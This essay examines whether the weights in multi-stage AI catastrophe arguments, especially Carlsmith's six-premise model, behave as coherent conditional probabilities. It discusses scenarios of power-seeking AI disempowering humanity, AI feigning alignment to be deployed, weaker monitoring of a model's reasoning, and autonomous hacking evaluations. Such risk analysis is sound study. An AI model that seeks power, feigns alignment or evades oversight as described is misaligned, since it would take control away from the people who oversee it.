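# Can the Numbers in Multi-Step AI Risk Arguments Be Read as Probabilities?

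## What is a staged AI risk argument, and what would make its numbers probabilities?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or some other irreversible loss. Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause one and, if so, how likely that is. Some give a single figure. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), reported one such estimate from a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Others write down a series of premises that together lead to catastrophe, attach a number to each and multiply the numbers. This is called a staged argument, and each premise is a stage.

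People treat the results as probabilities and calculate with them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes the case for bringing mathematicians into AI safety. If they could lower the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation multiplies a change in probability by the number of people alive, so it makes no sense if the starting number is something else, such as a score for how worried somebody feels. Until it is settled whether the number on a stage is a probability, "weight" is a useful neutral word for it.

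### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example of a staged argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He examines the worry that people will build AI systems with unintended objectives, that these systems will seek power because power helps with almost any objective, and that humanity will permanently lose control. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would let them do.

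| Stage | Premise (all by 2070) | Credence, April 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
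| 4 | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The percentages are credences, meaning one person's degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlsmith makes each premise after the first conditional on all the earlier ones, so the 65% at stage 4 is his credence that the damage occurs given that the first three premises are true.

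The report argues for some of the weights at length and for others only briefly. He took the 65% for stage 1 from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not discuss, and he admits that he has not thought much about stage 6. He keeps his number for stage 3 down because preventing such systems from seeking power may not be that hard with half a century to work on it, and because ordinary testing may expose the dangerous ones before anyone wants to use them. At stage 5 he stresses that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the disempowerment of everyone.

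Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. He calls the estimate highly unstable. When he used low and high values for the stages, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

These are one person's credences from April 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that put his total above 10%, but he gave no new values for the six stages. Expecting faster AI progress would not explain the increase by itself, because even with stages 1 and 2 at certainty and the other four at their 2021 values, the product is 9.9%. He must also have raised his probability for at least one of the later stages, unless he was counting routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, for which he had allowed an extra percentage point or two in 2021.

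Carlsmith's most recent figure, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), is a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys "the entire future of the human species". It has no 2070 deadline or stages, and he did not limit it to AI systems that seize power. It would be a mistake to plot it on one line with the 5% and the 10%, because the three figures don't all measure the same quantity.

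Carlsmith invites readers who disagree to substitute their own numbers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did so in the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided that he had set stage 4 too low and moved to about 4%. Because the total is a product, raising any one factor by a third raises the total by a third.

### The axioms and the chain rule

Probability theory rests on three axioms. Applied to credences, the first is that no credence is below 0. The second is that a statement that must be true has credence 1. The third is that if two statements are mutually exclusive, meaning that they cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

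Either a statement or its denial must be true, but not both, so their credences must add up to 1. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post in which Carlsmith shared his draft, used this rule to argue that his 5% implies roughly 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen. But the 95% covers every future in which at least one of the six premises fails. A power-seeking catastrophe could still happen in some of those futures, which is why Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound.

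Statements are collectively exhaustive if at least one of them must be true. Credences in a list of statements that are both mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive must add up to 1, however long the list is. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, contains a model intended to be collectively exhaustive about catastrophes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the entry assigns about 6% to catastrophes in which humans lose control of it and about 6% to all others, for a total of 12%. Adding the two figures is correct only if no catastrophe belongs to both groups.

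Multiplication enters through conditional probability, the probability of one statement on the supposition that another is true. Write P(A) for the probability of A, and P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. The definition, for any A with a probability above 0, is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is the chain rule for two stages:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

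If a town behind a levee has a 0.3 probability of a severe storm this winter, and the levee has a 0.5 probability of failing given a severe storm, then the probability of both a storm and a failure is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The two events are far from independent, because the levee rarely fails without a severe storm. If the probability of failure without one is 0.02, the overall probability of failure is 0.15 + (0.7 × 0.02) = 0.164. Multiplying 0.3 by this overall probability, instead of by the conditional probability of 0.5, would give about 0.05, which is about a third of the right answer.

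So people who object that a staged argument treats its stages as independent are objecting to something the chain rule does not involve. Independence is the special case in which P(B | A) happens to equal P(B). The chain rule holds however strongly the stages depend on one another, because the dependence is already inside the conditional numbers. For six stages the rule is

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

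The equation holds because each conditional probability on the right is defined as a fraction. The numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the next, leaving the probability that all six are true. This holds for any subject matter, whether or not the numbers are well informed. If a person's credences obey the probability axioms, and the six weights are that person's conditional credences, then the product is that person's credence that all six are true.

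Carlsmith's own figures show what the condition adds. In an appendix, he leaves out stage 2, the one about incentives, and lowers his weight for the technical premise from 40% to 35%, explaining that a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive to use without strong incentives. By the probability axioms, given stage 1, the 35% must be a weighted average of his credence with strong incentives (40%, in the 80% of cases where they exist) and his credence without them (in the remaining 20%). His credence without them must therefore be 15%. Carlsmith never wrote this number down, but he is committed to it if he holds the others, and one could ask him whether it seems right.

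One traditional argument for why credences should obey the probability axioms is that someone whose credences violate them can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a resident of the town has a credence of 0.3 in a storm and 0.5 in the levee failing if the storm comes, but 0.25 in both happening, when it should be 0.15. Suppose also that she will buy or sell bets at matching prices. She pays 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the storm comes and the levee fails. She sells for 50 cents a ticket worth $1 if the levee fails, with the money back if there is no storm. She also sells, for 15 cents, a ticket worth 50 cents if the storm comes. Because her credences are inconsistent, she loses 10 cents whether there is no storm, a storm without a levee failure, or a storm with one.

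Most people's numbers are probably not fully consistent with one another. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, parts of the ideal model of rational belief and choice are computationally intractable, so real agents with limited resources could not fully conform to it. This leaves open how closely the weights in any given staged argument match the ideal.

Any six weights between 0 and 1 can be the conditional probabilities in a coherent set of credences, as long as no premise follows from or contradicts the earlier ones. A person could settle on 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% after long thought or pick them at random, and the list would satisfy the probability axioms either way. A reason to doubt that the weights are probabilities can appear only when the same person gives other numbers that bear on the same question, or when someone examines how the person arrived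 at these.

### Event trees and logic trees

An event tree is a diagram of things that may happen, one after another, such as the storm and the levee's failure. The town's event tree first forks into "severe storm" (0.3) and "no severe storm" (0.7), and each of these branches forks again into "levee fails" and "levee holds". Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and the probabilities of the four paths add up to 1.

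Now suppose that the 0.5 came from an engineer who does not know whether the levee's core is clay or sand. A levee with a clay core fails in one out of ten severe storms, and one with a sand core fails in nine out of ten. The engineer finds clay and sand equally believable, which gives (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5. The fork between clay and sand belongs in a logic tree, a diagram whose branches are rival models or rival values of some quantity, weighted by the analyst's confidence in each. This fork represents uncertainty about what the core is already made of, rather than about a future event.

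Uncertainty that comes from chance variation in the world is usually called aleatory, and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge about the world is called epistemic. The 0.3 means that over many winters, severe storms should turn up in about three out of ten. The 0.5 describes the engineer's knowledge and doesn't match any frequency, because over a long series of storms the levee would fail in either about a tenth or about nine tenths of them.

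Because the engineer doesn't know what the core is made of, the outcome of one storm also affects the probability of failure in the next. If the levee fails and the town rebuilds it from the same material, the engineer should put the probability of failure in the next severe storm at 0.82, since the first failure is strong evidence that the core is sand.

Carlsmith's premises contain forks of both kinds. Stages 4 and 5 are events. At stage 4, AI systems either do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power or they do not, and his doubts about it are largely about what people might do first, such as heed earlier and smaller accidents. Stage 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. If history restarted from 2021 a hundred times, the damage at stage 4 would presumably occur in only some of the runs, while the difficulty of building safe systems would be much the same in all of them.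 That makes stage 3 more like the clay and the sand, but not exactly like them, because decades of research could make the task easier, and how much research gets done depends partly on events.

The remaining stages are harder to classify. Stage 2 seems mostly epistemic, because Carlsmith's 20% against it comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are not so useful for the tasks people want AI to do, which is a fact about the tasks. Stage 1 looks like an event with a deadline, but the date depends heavily on how difficult the systems are to build, which nobody knew in 2021. Stage 6 fits neither diagram well, because nothing further has to happen after stage 5, and what remains is a judgement about how good a future outside human control would be.

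Multiplying across this mixture is valid, because a person can have credences about storms and about clay, and the chain rule applies to all of them. But the 40% at stage 3 does not measure how often anything happens, so Carlsmith's 5% total, if it is a probability, must be a credence rather than a frequency.

### Four tests

A staged argument's weights have to pass several tests before anyone can read them as probabilities in this sense. One is that each weight must actually be conditional on the earlier stages, which labeling it "given 1 to 4" does not ensure. To weight stage 5 properly, a person has to imagine a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite whatever precautions people took, and work out what else would probably be true there. Carlsmith warns that this is difficult, and that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they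 are. Anyone who pictures today's world instead has put P(B) where P(B | A) should be, the same mistake that cut the levee figure to a third.

Each route to catastrophe must also be counted exactly once in the total. If a scenario fits two descriptions and its probability is included under both, the sum will be too high, and any scenario that fits none of the descriptions will be left out. Multiplying along a single chain avoids double counting, but it leaves out every route outside that chain.

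If someone's credences are coherent, the probability of a claim also doesn't depend on how it is divided into stages, and a broader claim is never less probable than a narrower one it includes. In an appendix, partly to counter the worry that a long list of premises pushes the total down, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), the dangerous kind is much easier to build (35%), and systems of that kind disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). These three are true in any future where all six original premises are, so the shorter version cannot have the lower probability. Yet its product is 4.6%, against 5.1% for the longer one. Both round to 5%, and half a point means little when Carlsmith works in steps of five points and asks readers to hold the numbers lightly. If two such versions differed by ten points, it would be hard to say which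 total, if either, the person believed.

A set of credences can pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong, because the axioms rule out only inconsistent numbers. The remaining question is whether anyone can check a credence against events. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, but he concedes that he has not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. Stage 1 could resolve within a few years, but one outcome is little evidence for or against a credence of 65%, which is compatible with either result. To find out whether someone's 65% deserves trust, one has to look at many of that person's forecasts at about that level and count how often they came true. Stage 5 happens at most once, and it is not clear that any observation would count for or against stage 6.

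## Do the later weights really take the earlier stages as given?

Assuming that stages 1 to 4 have come true also means assuming several other failures that probably came with them. Testing missed the problem, or caught it and somebody used the systems anyway. Regulators did not prevent their use. If smaller accidents came first, people did not learn enough from them. These failures are not in the wording of stage 5, but they all affect how likely humanity is to lose control for good.

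Carlsmith at least partly imagined such a world. He remarks that his probability for stage 4 "goes up a lot" once he supposes stages 2 and 3, and that by the time of trillion-dollar damage "things are looking dire". So his 65% and 40% are presumably higher than what he would give without those suppositions. It is harder to tell whether he raised them enough. An invented example illustrates how much this could matter.

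### An example in which alignment is hard or easy

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the objectives people intend. Suppose a forecaster takes stages 1 and 2 as given and thinks alignment is either hard or easy, with a credence of 0.5 in each. For each case, she assigns a weight to each of stages 3, 4 and 5, conditional on that case and the earlier stages.

| | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Product |
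|---|---|---|---|---|
| If alignment is hard | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.441 |
| If alignment is easy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Plain average of the two cases | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.104 |
| Correct conditional weight | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.2225 |

The plain averages equal Carlsmith's weights for these stages, and they multiply to 0.104. But the probability that all three stages come true is the average of the two products, (0.5 × 0.441) + (0.5 × 0.004) = 0.2225, which is more than twice as high.

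The plain averages are wrong because they keep hard and easy alignment at 50:50 at every stage. Before supposing stage 3, the forecaster has a credence of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 that alignment is hard and stage 3 is true, and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 that alignment is easy and stage 3 is true. Once she supposes that stage 3 is true, her credence in hard alignment should be 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875. The right weight for stage 4 is then (0.875 × 0.9) + (0.125 × 0.4), or about 0.84. Supposing stage 4 as well raises her credence in hard alignment to 0.94, and the weight for stage 5 is about 0.66.

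Carlsmith's weights for the other three stages multiply to 0.494. The total is his own 5.1% with the plain averages and 11% with the correct weights.

This is how large the error would be if Carlsmith had forgotten to condition, but it isn't evidence that he did. He presents his numbers as conditional, and they may well be. Suppose instead that the weights were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.42 if alignment is hard and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 if it is easy. The plain averages would be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.26, but the correct conditional weights would be almost exactly 0.4, 0.65 and 0.4, and 5% would be the right total.

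Nobody can tell from a list reading 40%, 65%, 40% whether its author conditioned each number on the earlier stages. It would help to ask the author how likely stage 4 is without assuming anything about stage 3. If the answer is still 65%, the author either has not conditioned or thinks the difficulty of alignment has no bearing on whether AI systems do enormous damage, which would be a strange view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the multiple-stage fallacy, complains that people who multiply many stages often supply unconditional numbers in this way.

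Averages of 0.4, 0.65 and 0.4 barely constrain the total unless we know how the stages are connected. The probability that all three come true can be as high as 0.4, if the facts that favour one stage favour the others as strongly as possible, or as low as 0, if the facts that favour one stage count against another. With Carlsmith's other weights, the total could be anywhere from 0 to about 20%.

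### Where the dependence comes from

In the example, the difficulty of alignment is a common cause, an underlying fact that makes several stages more likely to be true together. Nate Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the stages of such arguments usually share something like this. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and puts the danger far higher than Carlsmith does. In his view, if one or two surprising stages have already come true, something is probably pushing the world toward the remaining ones, so the later weights should rise steeply.

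In his replies, which Soares published with the comments, Carlsmith agreed with the reasoning. He suggested three candidates for this role: AI capabilities that grow very fast or in few hands, a general incompetence in how civilisation handles danger, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about things in general.

The last of these links the stages through what a person learns, rather than through cause and effect in the usual sense. Carlsmith pointed out that how easy alignment is seems to have little to do, causally, with when AI arrives or how well society responds to it. His illustration is a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Winning the lottery doesn't make lightning more likely to strike you, but if you won as predicted, you would have to take the prediction about lightning more seriously. Since the weights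 in Carlsmith's argument are credences, they should reflect this kind of dependence just as much as a physical one.

He also proposed fixing this by making the common cause a premise of its own. In the example, this means starting with "alignment is hard" at 0.5 and continuing with 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, which gives 0.2205. These weights are much easier to judge because the forecaster no longer has to keep revising her view of alignment. The other 0.002 comes from futures where alignment is easy and the stages come true anyway, and she has to add it separately. It's tiny here only because the weights in the easy case are so low. With several common causes the bookkeeping grows quickly, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, can help keep track of it.

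Soares has a more specific reason to think that stages 4 and 5 go together. He expects AI systems to become dangerous abruptly, so that few will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If he is right, stage 5 is very likely given stage 4. Soares gives stage 5 a weight of 95%. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with this number, and keeping Carlsmith's other five, raises the total from 5% to 12%.

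Carlsmith replied sympathetically to Soares and said he had been thinking about revising his number for stage 5 to reflect a greater correlation with trillion-dollar damage. This is the best evidence that his 40% was not conditional enough. It is unclear whether this explains any of the later rise in his total to above 10%, because he gave no reasons for it in his May 2022 note.

The argument depends on how suddenly capabilities arrive. Carlsmith objected that technologies such as aeroplanes and word processors were mediocre for a long time. In a world with many mediocre but misaligned AI systems, those systems could cause a costly disaster that fell far short of ending human control.

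### Accidents that make later stages less likely

An earlier stage can also make a later one less likely. Suppose a serious AI accident before 2035 has a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that a much larger failure later in the century has a probability of 0.3 without such an accident, but only 0.1 with one, because the accident would frighten governments into acting. The overall probability of the larger failure is then (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.18. Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 0.108 for the chance of both events. The correct figure is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so in this case forgetting to condition makes the product nearly twice as high as it should be.

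Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He describes AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure. People contain the damage, then recall products, pass laws, sign international agreements or ban some kinds of system. He notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, perhaps too much, and that humanity has so far refrained from cloning people.

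Suppose that, in the hard-or-easy example, trillion-dollar damage provokes a response like this, strong enough to halve the weight of stage 5 from 0.7 to 0.35 if alignment is hard and from 0.1 to 0.05 if it is easy. The probability of stages 3, 4 and 5 together falls from 0.2225 to about 0.111, and the total falls from 11% to 5.5%. The plain averages gave almost the same total, so a forecaster who ignored both kinds of dependence would have been nearly right only because the two errors happened to almost cancel.

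Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how strong the reaction would be. Soares's example is the coronavirus, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He predicted that it would not even conclusively end gain-of-function research worldwide, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. That research has dubious benefits and only a handful of academic defenders, while AI has much richer ones. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but countered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that still changed what countries were willing to build. He also imagined a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before humanity stops it by shutting down the internet. After that, he thought, countries might threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. According to Rob Bensinger's summary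 of his reply, Soares accepted that this might be enough but didn't expect an AI system to be capable of that and no more.

Carlsmith gives stage 4 only 65% partly because he expects a good number of smaller accidents first, so damage on the scale of a trillion dollars would mean people had not responded to them adequately. Supposing that stage 4 is true therefore means supposing that the earlier warnings failed or never came, which is a reason to expect a weak response at stage 5 too. The much larger damage at stage 4 could shock people who had dismissed the earlier accidents, but that shock would have to cut the risk roughly in half just to cancel the effect of alignment turning out to be hard. On balance, the dependence between these stages is more likely to be positive, so forgetting to condition on the earlier stages would make the total too low.

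### What changes when stage 1 comes true

Until a stage comes true, a forecaster can only imagine that it has. Stage 1 had a weight of 65% in 2021. If it is now certain and the later weights have not changed, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.9% (5.1% divided by 0.65). Carlsmith's 2021 numbers already implied this 7.9%, as his credence in catastrophe given that such systems become possible and affordable.

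Whether stage 1 has come true depends on how strictly one reads it. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring real power includes scientific research and hacking. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to a proof obtained through Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

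*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had given this network stronger security than the one in its earlier test and had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

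According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favored the model, because the institute had switched off its safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start. But InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a real web browser and a real operating system and built working attacks on them.

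The systems must also make and carry out plans. Carlsmith's standard for this is low enough that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meets it, and a model that spends hours working its way through an unfamiliar network easily meets it too. The remaining condition is strategic awareness. A system has it if it can answer questions about the effects of gaining power, such as what would follow from resisting a shutdown, roughly as well as a person can, and if it uses the same knowledge when it plans. Current models can answer such questions, but it is harder to observe how much they use that knowledge in planning, and a break-in on a simulated network is limited evidence that they do.

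Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise, and he chose to err on the side of including weaker systems. Read that way, stage 1 is probably already true. He personally prefers a stricter threshold, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, and these results do not show that machines have reached it. A reader in late 2026 could reasonably give stage 1 a weight of 90% or more, which raises the total above 7% with the other weights unchanged.

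But anyone who learns that stage 1 is true also learns when it came true and what the systems are like, and this is evidence about the later stages. Carlsmith kept his weight for stage 3 down partly because half a century is a long time to work on the problem, so his 40% must be an average over early and late arrival dates. Suppose that, given stage 1, he thought the systems were equally likely to arrive before and after 2040, and gave stage 3 a weight of 45% if they came early and 35% if they came late. Learning that they came early would then raise the total from 7.9% to 8.9%, and learning that they came late would lower it to 6.9%. The 7.9% is correct only for someone who has no idea which happened. Soares thinks the date matters a great deal. According to Bensinger's summary, when Carlsmith asked him how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares gave humanity much better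 odds.

The systems also carry information about the particular stages:

- Stage 2 now looks more likely, because companies are already building and selling these systems. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, two months after GPT-6 Astra.
- Stage 3 depends partly on whether testing exposes dangerous systems before anyone wants to use them. InfoQ notes a substantial decline in how well overseers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, which makes exposure less likely.
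- Stage 5 is more likely if AI systems speed up their own development, because people would then have less time to correct their mistakes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) covers OpenAI's decision to put the model in that tier.

Carlsmith thought AI systems might pretend to be aligned in order to be used, but he expected people to watch for this, and they do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for this behaviour, along with evaluations by two outside groups, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. If a model passes good tests of this kind, the weight of stage 3 should fall, and if it fails them publicly, the weight of stage 4 might fall because fewer people would want to use it.

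None of these observations translates into an agreed number. But replacing 65% with 100% and leaving the other five weights at their 2021 values is still a judgement that five years of evidence about them cancels out exactly.

### Common-cause failure in nuclear reactors

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear reactors have a similar problem with backup equipment. A reactor may have two emergency diesel generators so that one can run the cooling pumps if the other fails. But if the generators share a design, a fuel tank and a maintenance crew, a single mistake can disable both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. According to the textbook chapter *Common-Cause Failures*, analysts have considered it in nuclear risk studies since the early 1970s, and the aviation and offshore oil industries have studied it too. The International Atomic Energy Agency published a manual on it, *Procedures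 for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992).

The simplest way to handle common-cause failures is the beta-factor model. As the software company PTC explains in *Beta Factor Model*, the model separates failures that affect one component from those with a common cause, and assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group at once. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause.

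Suppose each generator has a probability of 0.01 of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, both would fail with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose that beta is 0.1, so that a tenth of the failures have a common cause:

- A common cause disables both generators with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Both fail separately with a probability of about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00008.

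The total is about 0.0011, or eleven times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of it comes from the common cause, which is why the model in PTC's version omits the second term. Adding a third generator of the same kind hardly helps, because the common cause would still disable all three once in a thousand times. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a million times.

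The same numbers can be written as a chain. The first generator fails with probability 0.01, and given that it has failed, the second fails with probability of about 0.11. An analyst who enters 0.01 for the second generator is doing the same thing as the forecaster who enters 0.65 for stage 4.

Reactor analysts also have to revise their numbers after a real failure. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) covers assessments that feed an observed failure into the risk model to estimate how serious it was. In its example, learning that one generator has failed raises the other's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.11. If mechanics then find water in the shared fuel tank, the probability rises close to 1. If they find a fault that only the first generator could have had, it drops back to about 0.01. The second generator's probability therefore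 depends more on why the first one failed than on the fact that it failed, and the same may well be true of stage 1.

Forecasters can easily write down the common cause separately for AI risk too, but they can't estimate the numbers in the same way. The nuclear industry has spent decades collecting data on common-cause failures, so it can estimate beta from counts of real breakdowns. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and a forecaster who says that stage 5 has a probability of 0.7 if alignment is hard is relying on judgement.

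The beta-factor model also cannot represent negative dependence. It can account for a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both generators, but not for a crew that sees the first one break down and takes more care with the second.

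## What if the branches overlap or leave something out?

Even if each number in a chain is correctly conditioned on the earlier steps, the chain covers only one route to catastrophe, and people who worry about AI usually have several in mind. An estimate of the total risk is too high if it double-counts overlapping routes and too low if it omits some.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of three routes: AI systems seize power, terrorists use AI to design a plague, and an AI arms race ends in nuclear war. Some of these could happen together, since an AI system might seize power in the middle of a war. The probability that at least one of them happens depends on how often they coincide:

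- If no two can happen together, it is 10% + 10% + 10% = 30%.
- If they are independent, the probability that none happens is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the total is 27.1%.
- If they always happen together or not at all, it is 10%.

The total probability can be no higher than the sum of the routes' weights and no lower than the largest single weight. It isn't safe to assume that the routes are independent, because they may have a common cause. Suppose each of three routes has a probability of 20% if governments handle AI badly and zero if they handle it well, the two cases are equally likely, and the routes are otherwise independent. Each route has an overall probability of 10%, but the probability of at least one is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 24.4%, compared with 27.1% if the routes were fully independent. The common cause lowers the total because the catastrophes tend to occur in the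 same futures, whereas in a chain it would raise the total because every stage has to come true.

Real lists of routes do overlap. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competitive pressure to deploy. They warn that these routes are neither mutually exclusive nor independent, since competition can weaken safeguards and people can misuse a system that acts on its own. If a company skips its tests to beat a rival and then loses control of a misaligned system, that disaster fits at least three of the four routes. Anyone who estimated the probability of each route separately and added the results could count it three times.

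### Adding routes that cannot overlap

The way to avoid double counting is to put the routes in order and count each one only in futures where the earlier ones have not happened. For two routes,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A).

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use this structure. "P(doom)" is the informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. Their tree has four forks:

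- *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned at that point.
- *p*₄ is the probability that, if its goals start out aligned, it is not corrigible, meaning that it will not correct them when circumstances change or people discover a mistake.

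There are two paths to catastrophe, and the formula adds them:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The factor (1 − *p*₃) prevents the two paths from overlapping. An AI system that takes over is either misaligned at that moment or not, so no future can lie on both. With all four probabilities at 50%, the paths have probabilities of 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Without the factor, the total would be 25%. The remaining futures are no transformative AI (50%), transformative AI without a takeover (25%) and a takeover that goes well (6.25%). Together with the 18.75%, they add up to 100%.

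The formula also shows how much a single chain can miss. In one of the paper's illustrations, transformative AI is certain, and the probabilities are 30% for a takeover, 30% for misalignment and 50% for non-corrigibility. The path through early misalignment then has a probability of 9%, and the path through later failure 10.5%. A chain that ended at "the AI is misaligned when it takes over" would leave out the second path, which is more than half of the risk. Growiec and Prettner chose these values to roughly match p(doom) figures that well-known people have given in public. They know of no expert estimates of the four components, so the example illustrates only the arithmetic.

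This tree covers every possible future, but it can still leave out risk because it assigns no AI risk to futures without a takeover. If terrorists used a powerful AI system to cause a catastrophe in one of those futures, the formula would count it as a good outcome. With all four probabilities at 50%, a 4% chance of such a catastrophe in the branch where transformative AI arrives without a takeover would add one percentage point to the total risk. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they ignore accidents and deliberate misuse, and say the total risk is therefore higher.

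### Why Carlsmith's total is a lower bound

Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound because some power-seeking catastrophes do not fit his six premises. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. They might unintentionally release a system that nobody would have wanted to use. AI systems that don't meet the definition in his premises might also seek power.

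The extra percentage point or two that Carlsmith allows for such cases is more optimistic than it may look. His estimate leaves about a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, so adding one or two points means that the chance of a power-seeking catastrophe in those futures is only about 1% or 2%. That may be reasonable, because the 95% includes all the futures where nobody can build the systems by 2070. Carlsmith also says he would be much less worried if he learned that one of his premises was false.

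He also deliberately leaves out catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking AI, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070, and an even looser lower bound on the probability of any AI catastrophe.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave the six premises weights that multiply to 30%. He put the probability of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at 35% to 40%, so between a seventh and a quarter of his total lies outside the premises. The premises also cover most of Carlsmith's total, leaving out between about a sixth and a little over a quarter, although he was counting only power-seeking catastrophes.

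Soares thinks Carlsmith's method leaves out more than Carlsmith realises. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith models catastrophe as requiring all of a set of conditions to be true, while Soares models it as requiring only one of several. When Carlsmith asked which scenarios his premises missed, Soares mainly mentioned the unintentional release of dangerous systems, along with a general category of strange and surprising ways one premise or another could be violated.

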